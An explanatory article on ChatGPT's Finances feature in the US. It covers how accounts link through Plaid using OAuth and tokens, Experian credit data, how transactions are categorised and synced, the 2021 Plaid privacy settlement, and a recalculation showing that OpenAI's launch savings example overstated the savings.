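# Plaid account linking and read-only access in ChatGPT's personal finance feature

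## What Finances in ChatGPT is and who can use it

Finances is a feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that lets people in the United States connect their bank, card, loan and investment accounts and ask questions about their money. OpenAI released it on 15 May 2026 as a preview for subscribers to Pro, its top personal plan, and has since opened it to free users. The accounts connect through Plaid, a US company whose software links apps to financial institutions. ChatGPT can read the data Plaid provides but cannot pay bills, place trades or move money.

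Once the accounts are connected, the user sees a dashboard. OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, lists panels for spending by category, upcoming payments, subscriptions, household bills, net worth and the make-up of an investment portfolio. A panel appears only if the connected accounts supply enough data. The user can also ask questions, either on the Finances page or in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's sample questions ask which subscriptions the user is paying for, whether there are any duplicate payments and how much cash to keep in checking. Users can add facts that no bank record contains, such as a loan from their parents or a rent they split with a partner. ChatGPT can save these as "financial memories" and use them in later conversations about money.

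OpenAI's launch announcement, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), showed two answers to a request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without connected accounts, ChatGPT gave general advice, such as setting a target, eating takeout twice a week instead of five times, and waiting 48 hours before an impulse purchase. With connected accounts, it used a salary of $110,000 and spending between 1 February and 9 May, which included about $1,620 on dining and drinks, $1,250 on shopping and $1,450 on transportation. It suggested setting a monthly cap for each of these categories, setting a weekly grocery target and cancelling a few subscriptions, and estimated the total saving at about $705 a month.

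The second answer is far more specific, but it overstates the savings. Dining came to $1,620 over those 98 days, or about $500 a month, so the proposed $450 cap would save about $50 a month, not the $200 listed in the plan. The caps on shopping ($300) and transportation ($400) have the same problem. Together, the three caps would save about $190 a month, not the $550 listed. OpenAI chose this example to show what connected data add, but the data did not prevent these errors.

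### The user, the bank, Plaid and OpenAI

A person's financial records are usually spread across several institutions, each with its own systems and login. For an app to read them all, its developer would have to build and maintain a connection to every institution. A data aggregator builds and maintains these connections so that many apps can use them. Plaid is a data aggregator. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as a service that helps developers integrate their applications with financial institutions' systems. OpenAI says Plaid maintains connections to more than 12,000 institutions and that more than 9,000 apps and services use it.

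Users who don't link their accounts have to give a chatbot their financial figures by typing them in or uploading them. In American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, Dylan Lerner, a digital banking analyst at the research firm Javelin Strategy, said that a chatbot without account access has to ask about every dollar of someone's financial life before it can give tailored advice. He called Plaid a "safe shortcut" to data from an authenticated source.

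Four parties take part in the arrangement:

- The user chooses which accounts to connect and gives permission to share their data. The user can later withdraw that permission.
- The bank, card issuer, lender or broker holds the money and the original records. It also determines how much data it makes available. Some institutions share balances but leave out the full transaction history, investment holdings or loan details.
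- Plaid connects to the institution with the user's permission and passes the data on.
- OpenAI receives the data, stores a synced copy and uses it for the dashboard and for ChatGPT's answers.

This split also determines where a user goes to fix a problem. If the bank requires a security code or a new password, the user signs in at the bank to resolve it. Plaid has its own support desk for connection problems. If a transfer between two of the user's own accounts shows up as spending, the user corrects it in ChatGPT, which can reclassify the transaction and remember the correction. Disconnecting ChatGPT leaves the user's Plaid connections to other apps in place.

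A Plaid representative told American Banker that the OpenAI integration works the same way as those with all its other clients, with encrypted connections and data shared only with the consumer's consent. If that is so, Lerner said, the link may create no new security risk for banks. He was less sure about what happens afterwards, and asked what data the AI model would see, retain and consume. OpenAI had not answered American Banker's question about how it stores and secures the data by the time the article was published.

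Lerner also saw a commercial threat to banks. He argued that they could end up providing the infrastructure for someone else's advice service if customers take their money questions to ChatGPT. He made this forecast at launch, when only Pro subscribers had the feature. In *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance*, Plaid's chief technology officer, Robinson (2026), presented the same shift as an opportunity for banks and financial technology companies, which are Plaid's customers.

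### Background and release

People were asking ChatGPT about money long before it could access their accounts. In its launch post, OpenAI said more than 200 million people a month did so, on topics including budgeting, investments and planning for future goals. Robinson repeated the figure the same day but did not independently confirm it. In the post, OpenAI does not explain how it counted these people or what qualifies as a finance question, and it does not limit the figure to the United States, the only country where Finances is available. The figure is best read as OpenAI's estimate of general interest in the subject, not as a count of people who have connected an account.

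A month before the launch, OpenAI hired the team of Hiro Finance, a start-up that made an AI assistant for managing personal finances. According to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Bolsters AI-Driven Financial Tools via Hiro Finance Acquisition* (2026), Hiro's founder, Ethan Bloch, disclosed the deal on 13 April 2026 and OpenAI confirmed it to reporters, but the price remained private. Hiro launched in 2024 and introduced its assistant about five months before the deal. Users entered their salary, debts and monthly expenses, and the software calculated financial scenarios and explained the results.

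The Decoder's *OpenAI acquires AI finance startup Hiro, which built a "personal AI CFO"* judged that OpenAI wanted the people more than the product, and later events fit that reading. *OpenAI Acquires Consumer Fintech Platform Hiro Finance* (Bowden, 2026) reported that the entire team moved to OpenAI. Hiro shut down on 20 April, and its former customers had until 13 May to export their data, two days before Finances appeared.

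It is not public how much of Finances the Hiro team built. Bloch announced the launch himself on LinkedIn and said he hoped to roll the feature out more broadly soon, which suggests he played a leading part in it. According to iAfrica, OpenAI acknowledged the team's expertise but did not credit it with the whole feature. OpenAI had probably begun the work before the team arrived, since the launch came barely a month after the hiring.

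The release then went in stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date most of them, and a news report supplies the last.

| Date in 2026 | What changed for users in the US |
|---|---|
| 15 May | Preview opens to Pro subscribers on the web and iOS |
| 25–26 June | Plus subscribers gain access; Android support begins for Pro and Plus |
| 21 September | Plus and Pro subscribers can add an Experian credit report and score |
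| 2 October | Free and Go users gain access on the web, iOS and Android |
| 12 November | Finances reaches the ChatGPT desktop app for Mac |

Sources differ slightly on when Plus subscribers got access to Finances. OpenAI's note on its launch post is dated 25 June, but the entry in its release notes is dated 26 June. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI's personal finance features for ChatGPT expands to more customers*, reported the change on 30 June. OpenAI often releases features gradually, so some subscribers may well have seen Finances several days after others.

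OpenAI said it began with a small group to learn from real use and eventually wanted to make the feature available to everyone. Lerner told American Banker that OpenAI might be using the feature to sell Pro subscriptions or to recover what it pays for account data. Selling subscriptions is a poor explanation of the company's longer-term plan, because the October expansion lets people connect an account without one. The cost of the data is harder to assess because OpenAI and Plaid haven't published the terms of their agreement.

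Press reports of the launch give different prices for Pro. By autumn OpenAI was selling Pro for $100, $200 and $500 a month, having added the $500 level on 29 September. Its help page for Finances doesn't distinguish between these levels.

As of late October, when OpenAI last revised that page, Finances was available in the United States to Free, Go, Plus and Pro users on the web, iOS and Android. Go is the cheapest paid plan, and OpenAI runs advertising on Free and Go. The page listed no business, enterprise or education plan. Finances came to the Mac app later. *Mac版ChatGPT新增"财务"入口* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, relayed OpenAI's announcement of 12 November that users who update the app will find Finances in its sidebar.

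OpenAI no longer treats the feature as a preview. In the Croatian edition of its release notes, *Napomene o izdanju*, the 2 October entry is labeled "GA" (generally available). In May OpenAI said that support for Intuit, the maker of tax and accounting software, was "coming soon" alongside Plaid, but the help page still names only Plaid and Experian as data sources.

### Credit reports through Experian

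Since September, Finances users have been able to connect their Experian credit report as well as their bank accounts. Experian is a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' reports on how people borrow and repay. The credit report connection does not use Plaid. OpenAI treats it as separate from the bank connection, and a user can have either one without the other.

To set up the credit connection, the user fills in a form run by Experian, which verifies their identity and asks for permission to share their credit report. OpenAI advises users to enter personal details and verification codes only in that form, never in the chat. OpenAI receives the connection status and the credit data the user has agreed to share. The check is a "soft inquiry", which does not lower a credit score.

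The user then sees the report and a VantageScore 3.0, a credit score from 300 to 850. A higher score indicates that a borrower is more likely to repay. The three large US credit bureaus, Experian, TransUnion and Equifax, developed the scoring model together. Many lenders use other models, or data from another bureau, so the score in ChatGPT may differ from the one a mortgage lender sees. Users can ask what is affecting their score or which card contributes most to their credit utilisation, the share of their available credit they have used. ChatGPT can explain an entry in the report, but it cannot dispute or correct the entry, or freeze the user's credit.

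Bank data sync automatically, while the credit report and score update once a month and show each balance as the lender last reported it. Someone who pays off a card may see the payment in the linked card account while the credit report still lists the old debt. Both figures can be correct for their dates, and OpenAI tells users to compare the dates before assuming an error. Users can also receive separate alerts about important changes to the report, such as a new account, address or credit inquiry.

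It is not entirely clear whether users on every plan can connect a credit report. OpenAI announced the feature for Plus and Pro in September. Its October notice to Free and Go users mentioned financial accounts but not credit scores. The later help page describes both connections without limiting either to particular plans.

Two other products are easy to confuse with Plaid account linking in Finances. The first is Experian's app inside ChatGPT, which lets Experian customers in the United Kingdom look up their credit scores, as PYMNTS's *Experian Lets UK Consumers Check Credit Through ChatGPT* (2026) reported in August. The app does not make Finances available in the UK. The second is Wallet, a payment feature for "dots", OpenAI's always-on software agents. According to OpenAI's *Release notes*, a US Pro subscriber can save a card in Wallet and approve individual purchases that the agent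 then makes. Users set up Wallet separately from any account linked through Plaid.

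## How a bank account is linked through Plaid

To link an account, a ChatGPT user picks a bank on screens that Plaid runs, signs in and agrees to share data. Plaid then issues OpenAI an access token, a secret string that lets OpenAI request the account's data without the user's password. OpenAI's help page explains the steps users take inside ChatGPT. Most of what is known about the rest comes from Plaid's developer documentation, which describes how linking works in any app.

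### From ChatGPT to the bank and back

Suppose a user wants to link a checking account at Chase. They open Finances from the ChatGPT sidebar and select "Get started", or type "@Finances, connect my accounts" in any conversation. They then select "Connect with Plaid". This opens Plaid Link, the software that displays Plaid's screens inside other companies' apps. For a bank like Chase, Plaid's *OAuth guide* gives the usual order of what follows:

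1. The user agrees on a consent screen to let Plaid connect the app to a financial institution.
2. The user selects Chase from the list of institutions. Plaid then explains which permissions the app needs, using the bank's own wording.
3. Link sends the user to Chase's website. On a phone with the Chase app installed, that app opens instead, and the user can sign in with a fingerprint or face scan. Chase and Chime are the only US banks that offer this through Plaid.
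4. The user signs in at Chase and chooses what to share. They might share the checking account but leave out a credit card under the same login.
5. Chase returns the user to Link, which confirms the connection and closes.

The first sync begins when the user returns to ChatGPT. OpenAI says this usually takes a few minutes, but in rare cases several hours. ChatGPT retrieves and categorises the data, then may show a summary of recent activity and suggested questions. After that, the Finances page shows when the account last synced.

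OpenAI confirms the first and last steps of this sequence: "Get started", "Connect with Plaid", signing in, choosing institutions, returning to ChatGPT and the first sync. In TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT's new finance feature*, a reviewer followed the same steps and found them as easy as setting up any other ChatGPT plug-in. He signed in, agreed to let Plaid share the information and saw his recent transactions appear. He did not name his banks or describe the Plaid screens, so his review shows that linking worked for one person but not how reliably it works across institutions.

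The evidence for the steps in between is indirect but strong. According to Plaid's *Link overview*, every app must use Link unless it buys only the few Plaid products that need no action from the user. Plaid also requires every app that connects to US institutions to support logins at the bank's own site. These requirements fit the Plaid representative's statement to American Banker that OpenAI's integration is no different from the rest.

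Some details could differ in Finances because Plaid lets each app customise parts of Link. Plaid also offers an optional mode for personal finance apps in which a user links several banks in one session. OpenAI tells users to select the "financial institutions" they want to connect, and the plural suggests that Finances uses this mode. Plaid also lets some users save their account details under a verified phone number so that they can link the same account faster in another app, but OpenAI doesn't mention this option.

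### The tokens behind the screens

The app and Plaid exchange three tokens to link an account. The first is a link token, which the app's server requests from Plaid before any screen appears. The request identifies the user and lists the Plaid products the app needs, such as transactions. The app then uses the link token to open Link.

Once the user has signed in and chosen their accounts, Link gives the app a public token, a temporary code used only to get an access token. The app's server sends the public token to Plaid and receives the access token. The server stores the access token and includes it in every later request for data. Because the server exchanges the tokens directly with Plaid, the lasting access token never has to pass through the user's browser or phone.

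Each access token covers one "Item", which Plaid's *Token endpoints* defines as a login at a financial institution. A checking account and a credit card under one Chase login can therefore share a token, while a brokerage account at Fidelity needs a separate one. Plaid calls the access token permanent, but it can be used to get new data only while Plaid can still access the account. If the user's consent expires or the user withdraws it, the Item goes into an error state until the user signs in again.

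Plaid also needs its own permission from the bank. According to Plaid's guide for financial institutions, Plaid requests access on behalf of the app, and the bank authenticates the customer and issues its tokens to Plaid. In the process described in Plaid's *Implementing the OAuth flow*, Plaid redirects the user to the bank, the user signs in and passes a second security check, and the bank sends back a code that Plaid exchanges for the tokens. If Finances follows this standard procedure, OpenAI has a token that works at Plaid, but only Plaid has the tokens that work at the bank, so every request from OpenAI for balances or transactions goes through Plaid.

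In its first request, an app can mark a type of data as required. If the user declines to share that data at the bank, Link shows an error and prompts them to start again. OpenAI says ChatGPT can access balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but has not said which of these it marks as required, so it is unclear whether a user could, for example, share their balances but withhold their transactions.

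### OAuth and bank passwords

Signing in at the bank's own site is part of OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to their data without giving it their password. Plaid also supports an older method, in which the user types their bank username and password into Plaid's screen. The two methods compare as follows:

| | OAuth | Bank password given to Plaid |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user signs in | The bank's website or app | A Plaid screen inside the app |
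| Who receives the password | The bank | Plaid, which uses it to reach the account |
| What the app receives | A Plaid access token | A Plaid access token |
| How the user can end access | In the app, through Plaid or, at many banks, on the bank's website | In the app or through Plaid; changing the bank password also interrupts access |

A third arrangement, called "managed OAuth" in Plaid's 2021 legal settlement, falls between these two. The user types the password into Plaid's screen, and Plaid uses it to obtain a token under a formal agreement with the bank but does not store the password. A user therefore cannot tell from a Plaid password screen alone whether Plaid will keep the password.

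Most of the largest US banks use OAuth. A Plaid support article lists Citi, Wells Fargo, Chase, Bank of America, Capital One, PNC, U.S. Bank, American Express, Merrill and the credit union Navy Federal among the major institutions that do. Plaid published the article in 2023 and last edited it on 3 June 2026, shortly after Finances launched. Plaid's developer guide adds Charles Schwab, Fidelity, TD Bank and USAA, which all require customers to renew their OAuth consent periodically.

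Some connections still use passwords, however. Plaid says that "a number of" US institutions use OAuth, especially larger ones, whereas its use is universal in the UK and the European Union. OpenAI's advice on login errors also suggests that some Finances connections use passwords. OpenAI tells users to retry in Plaid without autofill or a password manager, and warns that Plaid may treat passwords as case-sensitive even if the bank doesn't. That warning would make little sense if every user signed in directly with their bank. OpenAI has not said how many Finances connections use passwords, but smaller banks and credit unions are the most likely to use them.

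With OAuth, users can also cut off access through their bank, since many banks list the companies that can read a customer's data and let the customer remove them. Plaid's connection then goes into an error state within about 24 to 48 hours. If a user withdraws access to only one account, Plaid stops returning that account but doesn't notify the app, so the account could disappear from the user's finances in ChatGPT without an obvious explanation.

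Chase customers can narrow what they share only on the bank's site, in its Security Center. For example, they can stop sharing a savings account there while continuing to share a checking account. If a customer removes Chase from an app and later links it again with the same login, the earlier selection of accounts still applies.

### The lawsuit over Plaid's login screens

A privacy case centred on Plaid's password screens ended four years before Finances launched. Between May and July 2020, people who had linked their bank accounts to payment apps such as Venmo, Coinbase and Cash App filed five lawsuits against Plaid. A federal court in California combined them into one case.

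According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Approval of a Class Action Settlement* (2021), the plaintiffs alleged that Plaid had designed its login screens to look like those of individual banks and had not told users that they were not dealing with their bank. They also alleged that Plaid had used the passwords to collect a large amount of banking data and had routinely sold that data to third parties. In April 2021 the court dismissed some claims and allowed others to proceed, including invasion of privacy and a claim under California's anti-phishing law. The two sides settled that summer, so the court never decided whether the allegations were true.

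Plaid agreed to pay $58 million to settle a class action, and the court approved the deal on 20 July 2022 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2022). About 98 million people were eligible, but only about 1.26 million had filed a claim by early May 2022. The class's lawyers estimated that each claimant would receive roughly $31.50. If every eligible person had claimed, an equal share would have been 59 cents before legal fees and other costs.

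Two class members objected that the payments were too small. The court rejected the objection, noting that nobody in the class had lost money out of pocket and that the case would have been risky to pursue. It also gave weight to the changes that Plaid had agreed to make:

- Plaid's consent screen had to name the company, explain its role, link to its privacy policy and require users to agree explicitly.
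- The password screen had to tell users that they were giving their credentials to Plaid. It could no longer use the colour scheme of the user's bank.
- Plaid had to delete transaction data that it had collected from people whose apps had never asked for it. It also had to delete the data of users whose login details no longer worked.
- From then on, Plaid could store only the types of data that an app requested or that Plaid needed to provide its services, unless the user expressly agreed to more.
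- Plaid had to promote Plaid Portal, the website where people manage their connections, and explain its data practices in more detail.

Plaid had up to 180 days to make any changes these commitments required, and the commitments then lasted three years. Unless an appeal delayed the start, they had expired by early 2026, a few months before ChatGPT users could link accounts. Plaid may well have kept the changes, but the settlement probably no longer requires them.

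The settlement did not cover accounts that people had connected only through OAuth or managed OAuth. The complaint about imitation login screens doesn't apply to ordinary OAuth, because the user logs in on the bank's own site. The complaint about excessive data collection depends less on the login method, since an OAuth permission can also cover more data than an app needs.

### What the 12,000 figure covers

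At launch, OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT supported more than 12,000 financial institutions, but Robinson gave the same figure for Plaid's whole network. Nobody has published a count of the institutions that work with Finances.

The number of usable institutions is probably lower than 12,000. OpenAI warns that some institutions Plaid supports may not provide the data Finances needs, and that Plaid may no longer connect reliably to some it supported in the past. Plaid also operates in Canada and Europe, and neither company says whether the 12,000 includes institutions there. Those institutions would be of little use to most people in the United States.

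Banks can also decide which apps to allow. Chase and PNC require each company to complete a security questionnaire before its app can connect through Plaid. Schwab may take up to six weeks to grant an app access after Plaid approves it. An institution in Plaid's network can therefore be missing from a particular app.

For well-known institutions, the harder question is how completely and how long a connection works. Quartz named Chase, Schwab, Fidelity and Capital One among those that ChatGPT users could connect at launch. All four use OAuth, but Plaid's guide shows that they differ in other ways:

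| Institution | Consent renewal | Limits in Plaid's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Chase | No regular renewal listed | Users can remove individual accounts only on Chase's own site |
| Charles Schwab | Every 12 months | Linking the same login again with different accounts cancels the earlier connection |
| Fidelity | Every 12 months | None listed |
| Capital One | Every 12 months | No pending transactions; users cannot link a credit card with a past-due payment |

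Chase also cancels an earlier connection when a user links the same login again with a different set of accounts.

Capital One does not share pending transactions, so a purchase does not reach ChatGPT until the bank has finished processing it. A user who asks what they spent this week may therefore get a figure that is too low. The bank's rule on past-due cards also excludes some of the people most likely to want help planning how to pay off their debt. They can still describe the card to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT would then rely on their figures and would not receive new charges.

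Data from other institutions may have smaller gaps, such as missing interest rates or payment due dates, or a short transaction history. If an answer looks incomplete, users can ask ChatGPT which data it used.

### When a connection fails

If an account won't connect or refresh, OpenAI first advises signing in directly with the bank. This shows whether the login works and may reveal a request from the bank that the user has missed. If the login works there but Plaid reports an invalid username or password, the user should check for capital letters, typing errors and extra spaces, then try again without autofill.

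Finances shows "action required" when the user must do something before the bank will share data. The user may need to enter a security code, answer a security question, accept new terms, reset a password, update contact details or unlock the account.

Sometimes an account won't link because the customer hasn't turned on a setting that lets outside companies read it. NerdWallet's *Trouble linking your bank account*, written for users of another app that connects through Plaid, says many banks require customers to allow this explicitly. A third app's support page, *Depository liability account institution specifics*, directs Schwab customers to a switch for third-party access in their security settings. It also warns that the brokerage E*Trade does not support one of its own security methods, Security ID, through Plaid, so someone who uses that method could enter everything correctly and still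 fail to connect. Neither page concerns ChatGPT, but both describe how institutions treat Plaid connections, so Finances users may well run into the same problems.

When a user's bank password changes, Plaid's general procedure is to send them through Link again to repair the existing connection. But if the username has changed, OpenAI tells users to remove the connection and link the account again.

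Connections can also lapse without any change by the user, because consent expires after a year at Schwab, Fidelity, Capital One and several other institutions. Plaid notifies the app a week beforehand, and the app can then ask the user to renew. If the user doesn't renew in time, the data stop updating until they sign in again. Finances launched in May 2026, so its first users should start to reach this limit in May 2027.

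Bank of America customers may have to sign in again earlier, because Plaid has been moving existing connections to a new version of the bank's system throughout 2026. An affected connection stops working if the user doesn't sign in within a week of Plaid's notice to the app. Similar interruptions can occur when a bank switches from passwords to OAuth. Plaid normally spreads this change over 90 days, during which some customers may be using OAuth while others still connect with passwords.

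During an outage at the bank, the only remedy is to wait. Finances may continue to show data from the last successful sync, so the dashboard can look normal while its figures are out of date. Before relying on a checking balance, for instance to decide whether they can afford a large payment, users should check the time of the last sync or the balance at the bank.

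## How account data become a dashboard and answers

Once a user links an account, ChatGPT can access up to four kinds of data: balances, transactions, investments and liabilities. Plaid's documentation lists the fields Plaid can supply to any app, but OpenAI has not said which of them it requests, so ChatGPT may not receive them all.

### The four kinds of data

The questions in this table are among OpenAI's own samples.

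| Data | Main fields Plaid documents | A question they can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balances | Current balance, available balance, credit limit, yield on savings | How much cash should I keep in checking? |
| Transactions | Amount, dates, merchant, category, location, pending status | Where did I spend the most money this month? |
| Investments | Holdings, quantity, price, purchase cost, trades, dividends | How is my portfolio allocated? |
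| Liabilities | Amount owed, interest rates, minimum payment, due date, loan term | What's a practical plan to pay down my credit card debt? |

**Balances.** A checking account usually has two balances. According to Plaid's *Liabilities*, a reference page for developers, the current balance is the total in the account. The available balance typically subtracts pending payments and adds pending deposits. Someone with $1,500 in checking and a pending $300 payment has $1,200 available. On a credit card, the current balance is the debt and the available balance is unused credit. ChatGPT has to consider the account type, because $3,000 available in checking is the user's own money, but on a card it is money they could borrow.

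A transaction can have both an authorisation date and a posting date. A purchase authorised on 31 October may post on 2 November, so the choice of date can change which month's total includes it. According to Plaid's *Transactions*, the data can also include the shop's address and coordinates, which are most often available for large chains.

Plaid can supply up to 24 months of transactions, but it requests only 90 days from the bank unless the app requests more. The app sets the amount when it first requests transactions, and the user has to link the account again if the app later needs older records. With 90 days of history, a subscription that renews once a year would usually be missing. OpenAI has not said how much history it requests. SiliconANGLE reported that ChatGPT can show how monthly spending changed over 12 months, which suggests OpenAI requests more than the default.

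**Investments.** Plaid separates facts about a security, such as its name, ticker symbol and price, from facts about the user's stake in it. The sample record in Plaid's *Introduction to Investments* shows two shares of a bond fund, bought for $4.75 and $5.25 and now worth $10.42 each. The holding cost $10 and is worth $20.84, a gain of $10.84. The purchase dates and prices could also help someone estimate the tax on a sale, but some institutions do not supply them. Plaid's investment data cover more than 3,200 institutions in the United States and Canada, far fewer than the 12,000 in its whole network.

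**Liabilities** records contain the terms of a debt, which a list of payments does not show. Plaid's *Introduction to Liabilities* covers credit cards, mortgages, student loans, other loans and lines of credit. Its sample credit card has four interest rates: 0% on a special offer, 12.5% on purchases, 15.24% on transferred balances and 27.95% on cash advances. A good repayment plan would take these differences into account. For a mortgage, the fields include the interest rate, the date the loan ends, the next payment and any penalty for paying early. If an institution leaves out the interest rate, the user has to supply it before ChatGPT can compare debts by cost.

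### Syncing and categories

After the first download, an app can ask Plaid for only the changes by sending back a bookmark from its previous request. Plaid then returns any transactions that are new, changed or no longer in the bank's records. Plaid typically checks for new transactions one to four times a day, depending on the institution. It checks debts about once a day and investments at least once each trading day, and it detects most changes in holdings overnight.

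The data behind ChatGPT's answers may be several hours old, although Robinson described the answers as "real-time". A purchase at lunchtime might not appear until the next day. Plaid sells an add-on that lets an app request an immediate check for transactions, and Plaid can also fetch a live balance. OpenAI has not said whether Finances uses either option.

Plaid also gives each transaction a broad category and a more detailed one. Plaid's older post *Introducing a new categorization taxonomy and category list* describes roughly 16 broad and 104 detailed categories. Plaid revised the scheme in December 2025. It reported up to 10% higher accuracy for broad categories and 20% for detailed ones, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Launches Predictive Transaction Categories to Support AI for Banks*.

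Plaid can supply a confidence level with each category. "Very high" means Plaid is more than 98% confident that the category fits, and "high" means more than 90%. Even if every transaction had the top rating, a month with 100 purchases could include one or two in the wrong category. OpenAI says ChatGPT categorises the data after linking, but doesn't say whether it keeps Plaid's categories or assigns its own.

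### Why Plaid built a transaction model

Bank descriptions of transactions are often hard to interpret. Lunch at a café might appear under a shortened version of the café's name, mixed with a store number and the name of its card payment processor. Chetlapalli and Yao (2026), two Plaid managers, explain in *Building a transaction foundation model to power intelligent finance* that one merchant can appear in dozens of forms and that the same text can have different meanings. For example, a Zelle payment to a friend could be rent, a gift or a share of a restaurant bill.

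To deal with this, Plaid trained a model on anonymised transactions from across its network. The model converts each transaction into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. The training method, called contrastive learning, brings transactions with the same financial meaning close together, even if their descriptions differ, and separates transactions that look alike but record different events. Plaid then uses the embeddings for tasks such as identifying a merchant, choosing a category or deciding whether a deposit is income.

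When Finances launched, Robinson said the model could classify income "48% more accurately", but Plaid gave no baseline for this figure. Its earlier announcements of the same gain, by Chetlapalli and Yao and by Shin and Manning (2026) in *Meet the new engine behind Plaid Income*, also gave no baseline and did not specify which measure had improved.

The omission matters because very different results could fit the claim. A 48% improvement could mean that the share of deposits classified correctly rose from 50% to 74%, which would still leave about a quarter misclassified. It could also mean that errors fell by 48%, from 10% to 5.2% of deposits, which would raise accuracy from 90% to 94.8%.

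Shin and Manning gave one absolute figure, 84% precision for earned income in Plaid's income product for lenders. This means that about one in six deposits the product labels as earned income is something else. They said that achieving this precision did not lower recall, the share of real earnings that the product finds, but gave no number for recall. Neither company has said that Finances uses this product, so the 84% figure may not apply to ChatGPT.

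Other gains from the transaction model are smaller. Chetlapalli and Yao reported a 14% improvement in detecting loan payments and a 22% improvement in classifying bank fees. In a summary of its product announcements, Plaid (2026) reported a 13% improvement in overall categorisation. That figure is probably more relevant to someone asking about spending, although it also lacks a baseline.

In June, *Learning the grammar of money with a sequential foundation model* (Chetlapalli and Yao, 2026) introduced a second model that learns from sequences of transactions. A sequence can contain information that one record lacks. For example, a single $1,800 deposit could be almost anything, but the same deposit every second Friday is probably pay. It is not public whether this model contributes to the data in Finances.

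### The dashboard and financial memories

The dashboard's spending panels total the transactions in each category and compare the current month with recent ones. The subscriptions panel identifies repeated charges and shows the amount, frequency and next date of each. Plaid offers apps a ready-made summary of recurring payments, for which it recommends at least 180 days of history, but OpenAI has not said whether it uses that summary. Users can reorder or hide the panels.

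Net worth is what a person owns minus what they owe, so a missing asset makes it look too low. If a homeowner linked a $300,000 mortgage but no source for the value of the house, the calculation would subtract the debt without adding the house. Users can tell ChatGPT about property and other assets that they cannot link, but OpenAI does not say whether the net worth panel then includes them or whether ChatGPT only considers them in conversation.

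Financial memories can also keep ChatGPT from misreading a transaction. If someone pays $2,400 in rent and their partner covers half, the bank record shows a $2,400 payment. A memory that the rent is shared lets ChatGPT budget $1,200 as the person's own cost. Another user might save an instruction to keep at least $2,000 in checking. Bank records don't contain that preference, but it changes the answer when they ask how much they can afford to invest.

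A memory is only as accurate as what the user said, and unlike a bank balance, it does not update automatically. If someone pays off a loan from their parents in cash, ChatGPT may keep planning around the debt until they correct the memory. Users can view their financial memories on the Finances page and delete any that are wrong.

When ChatGPT uses linked data in an answer, it may cite the records behind it, so the user can check which transactions it included. OpenAI has not explained how ChatGPT selects those records, or whether the language model does the arithmetic or runs code to do it. This would be useful to know because a total can be wrong even when every transaction is correct.

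### How spending totals go wrong

Credit card bills are an easy way to count spending twice. Suppose someone buys $2,000 of goods with a card in October and pays the whole bill from checking. If both accounts are linked, the purchases and the payment produce three entries. Plaid records money leaving an account as a positive amount and money entering it as a negative amount:

| Account | Entry | Amount in Plaid's format |
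|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Purchases | $2,000 |
| Checking | Payment to the card company | $2,000 |
| Credit card | Payment received | −$2,000 |

The person spent $2,000. An app that adds up all the money leaving both accounts would report $4,000. To avoid this, it has to classify the payment from checking as a transfer between the person's own accounts and leave it out of the total.

If the user has linked only the checking account, the $2,000 payment should count as spending because it is the only record of the card purchases. Leaving it out would reduce the reported spending to zero. Including it gives the right total but doesn't show what the person bought, so the best solution is to link the card.

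OpenAI lists several other causes of inaccurate spending figures:

- **Transfers.** Moving $500 from checking to savings is not spending, but the checking account records $500 going out.
- **Reimbursements.** Someone who pays $400 for a group dinner and gets $300 back from friends has spent $100. If ChatGPT treats the $300 as income, it will overstate both their spending and their income.
- **Pending duplicates.** A restaurant may authorise $60 on a card and later charge $72, including the tip. If both entries remain, the meal appears to cost $132. Plaid can supply an identifier that matches the final charge to the pending one, so the app can remove the duplicate.
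- **Missing accounts or transactions.** If someone buys groceries with a card they haven't linked, their grocery total will be too low. An incomplete sync has the same effect.

Most of these errors make spending look too high, but missing accounts make it look too low. A total can therefore look reasonable when two errors partly cancel out. Reclassifying works well for transactions that ChatGPT has access to. A missing account is harder to notice, since the list of transactions may look normal without it.

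### Checking the savings plan

OpenAI's launch example contains a different kind of error. The spending totals may be correct, but the advice based on them is not. In the earlier comparison of dining, shopping and transportation, the proposed caps would save much less than the savings stated in the plan. The same calculation can cover the whole plan.

The table below converts each 98-day total into a monthly average to work out what each change would save. The plan also gave a range for each saving, such as $150 to $250 for dining, but the last column uses the single figures from its final total:

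| Category | Average monthly spending | Proposed change | Recalculated monthly saving | Saving in the plan's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining and drinks | $503 | $450 a month | $53 | $200 |
| Shopping | $388 | $300 a month | $88 | $200 |
| Transportation | $450 | $400 a month | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries and household | $668 | $125–$150 a week | $16–$124 | $125 |
| Subscriptions and bills | $130 | Cancel one or two | $30, as in the plan | $30 |
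| Total | $2,140 | | $237–$345 | $705 |

The plan would save roughly $240 to $350 a month, between a third and a half of the promised $705. The grocery estimate is reasonable if the person meets the stricter weekly target. The subscription estimate is also plausible, but readers can't check it because the post doesn't list individual subscriptions. Most of the gap comes from the other three categories. Saving $705 would require cutting total spending in the five categories by about a third, far more than the proposed limits require.

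Using averages could understate the real savings, because a cap has no effect in a month when spending is already below it but can save a lot in an expensive month. For the dining cap to have saved an average of $200 a month, however, spending would have had to be very uneven, such as about $1,100 in one month and only $525 over the other ten weeks. The post gives no monthly figures to support this. Even if none of the dining spending fell in May, the average from February to April would be $540 and the cap would save $90 a month.

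The error matters because the plan then calls for an automatic transfer of $500 a month to savings. If the changes free up only $240 to $350 a month, the transfer exceeds that amount by about $150 to $260. Someone without enough spare income to cover the difference could run short in checking or put more spending on a credit card.

The Decoder's launch report, *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account*, repeated the $705 figure. The number looks credible because it appears with precise spending totals and a list of amounts that add up to $705.

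### OpenAI's benchmark and outside reviews

In the launch post, OpenAI also reported scores on a personal finance benchmark it had created. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model for Finances at launch, scored 79 out of 100. GPT-5.5 Pro, available to Pro subscribers, scored 82.5. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to evaluate the feature and grade ChatGPT's answers to difficult personal finance tasks.

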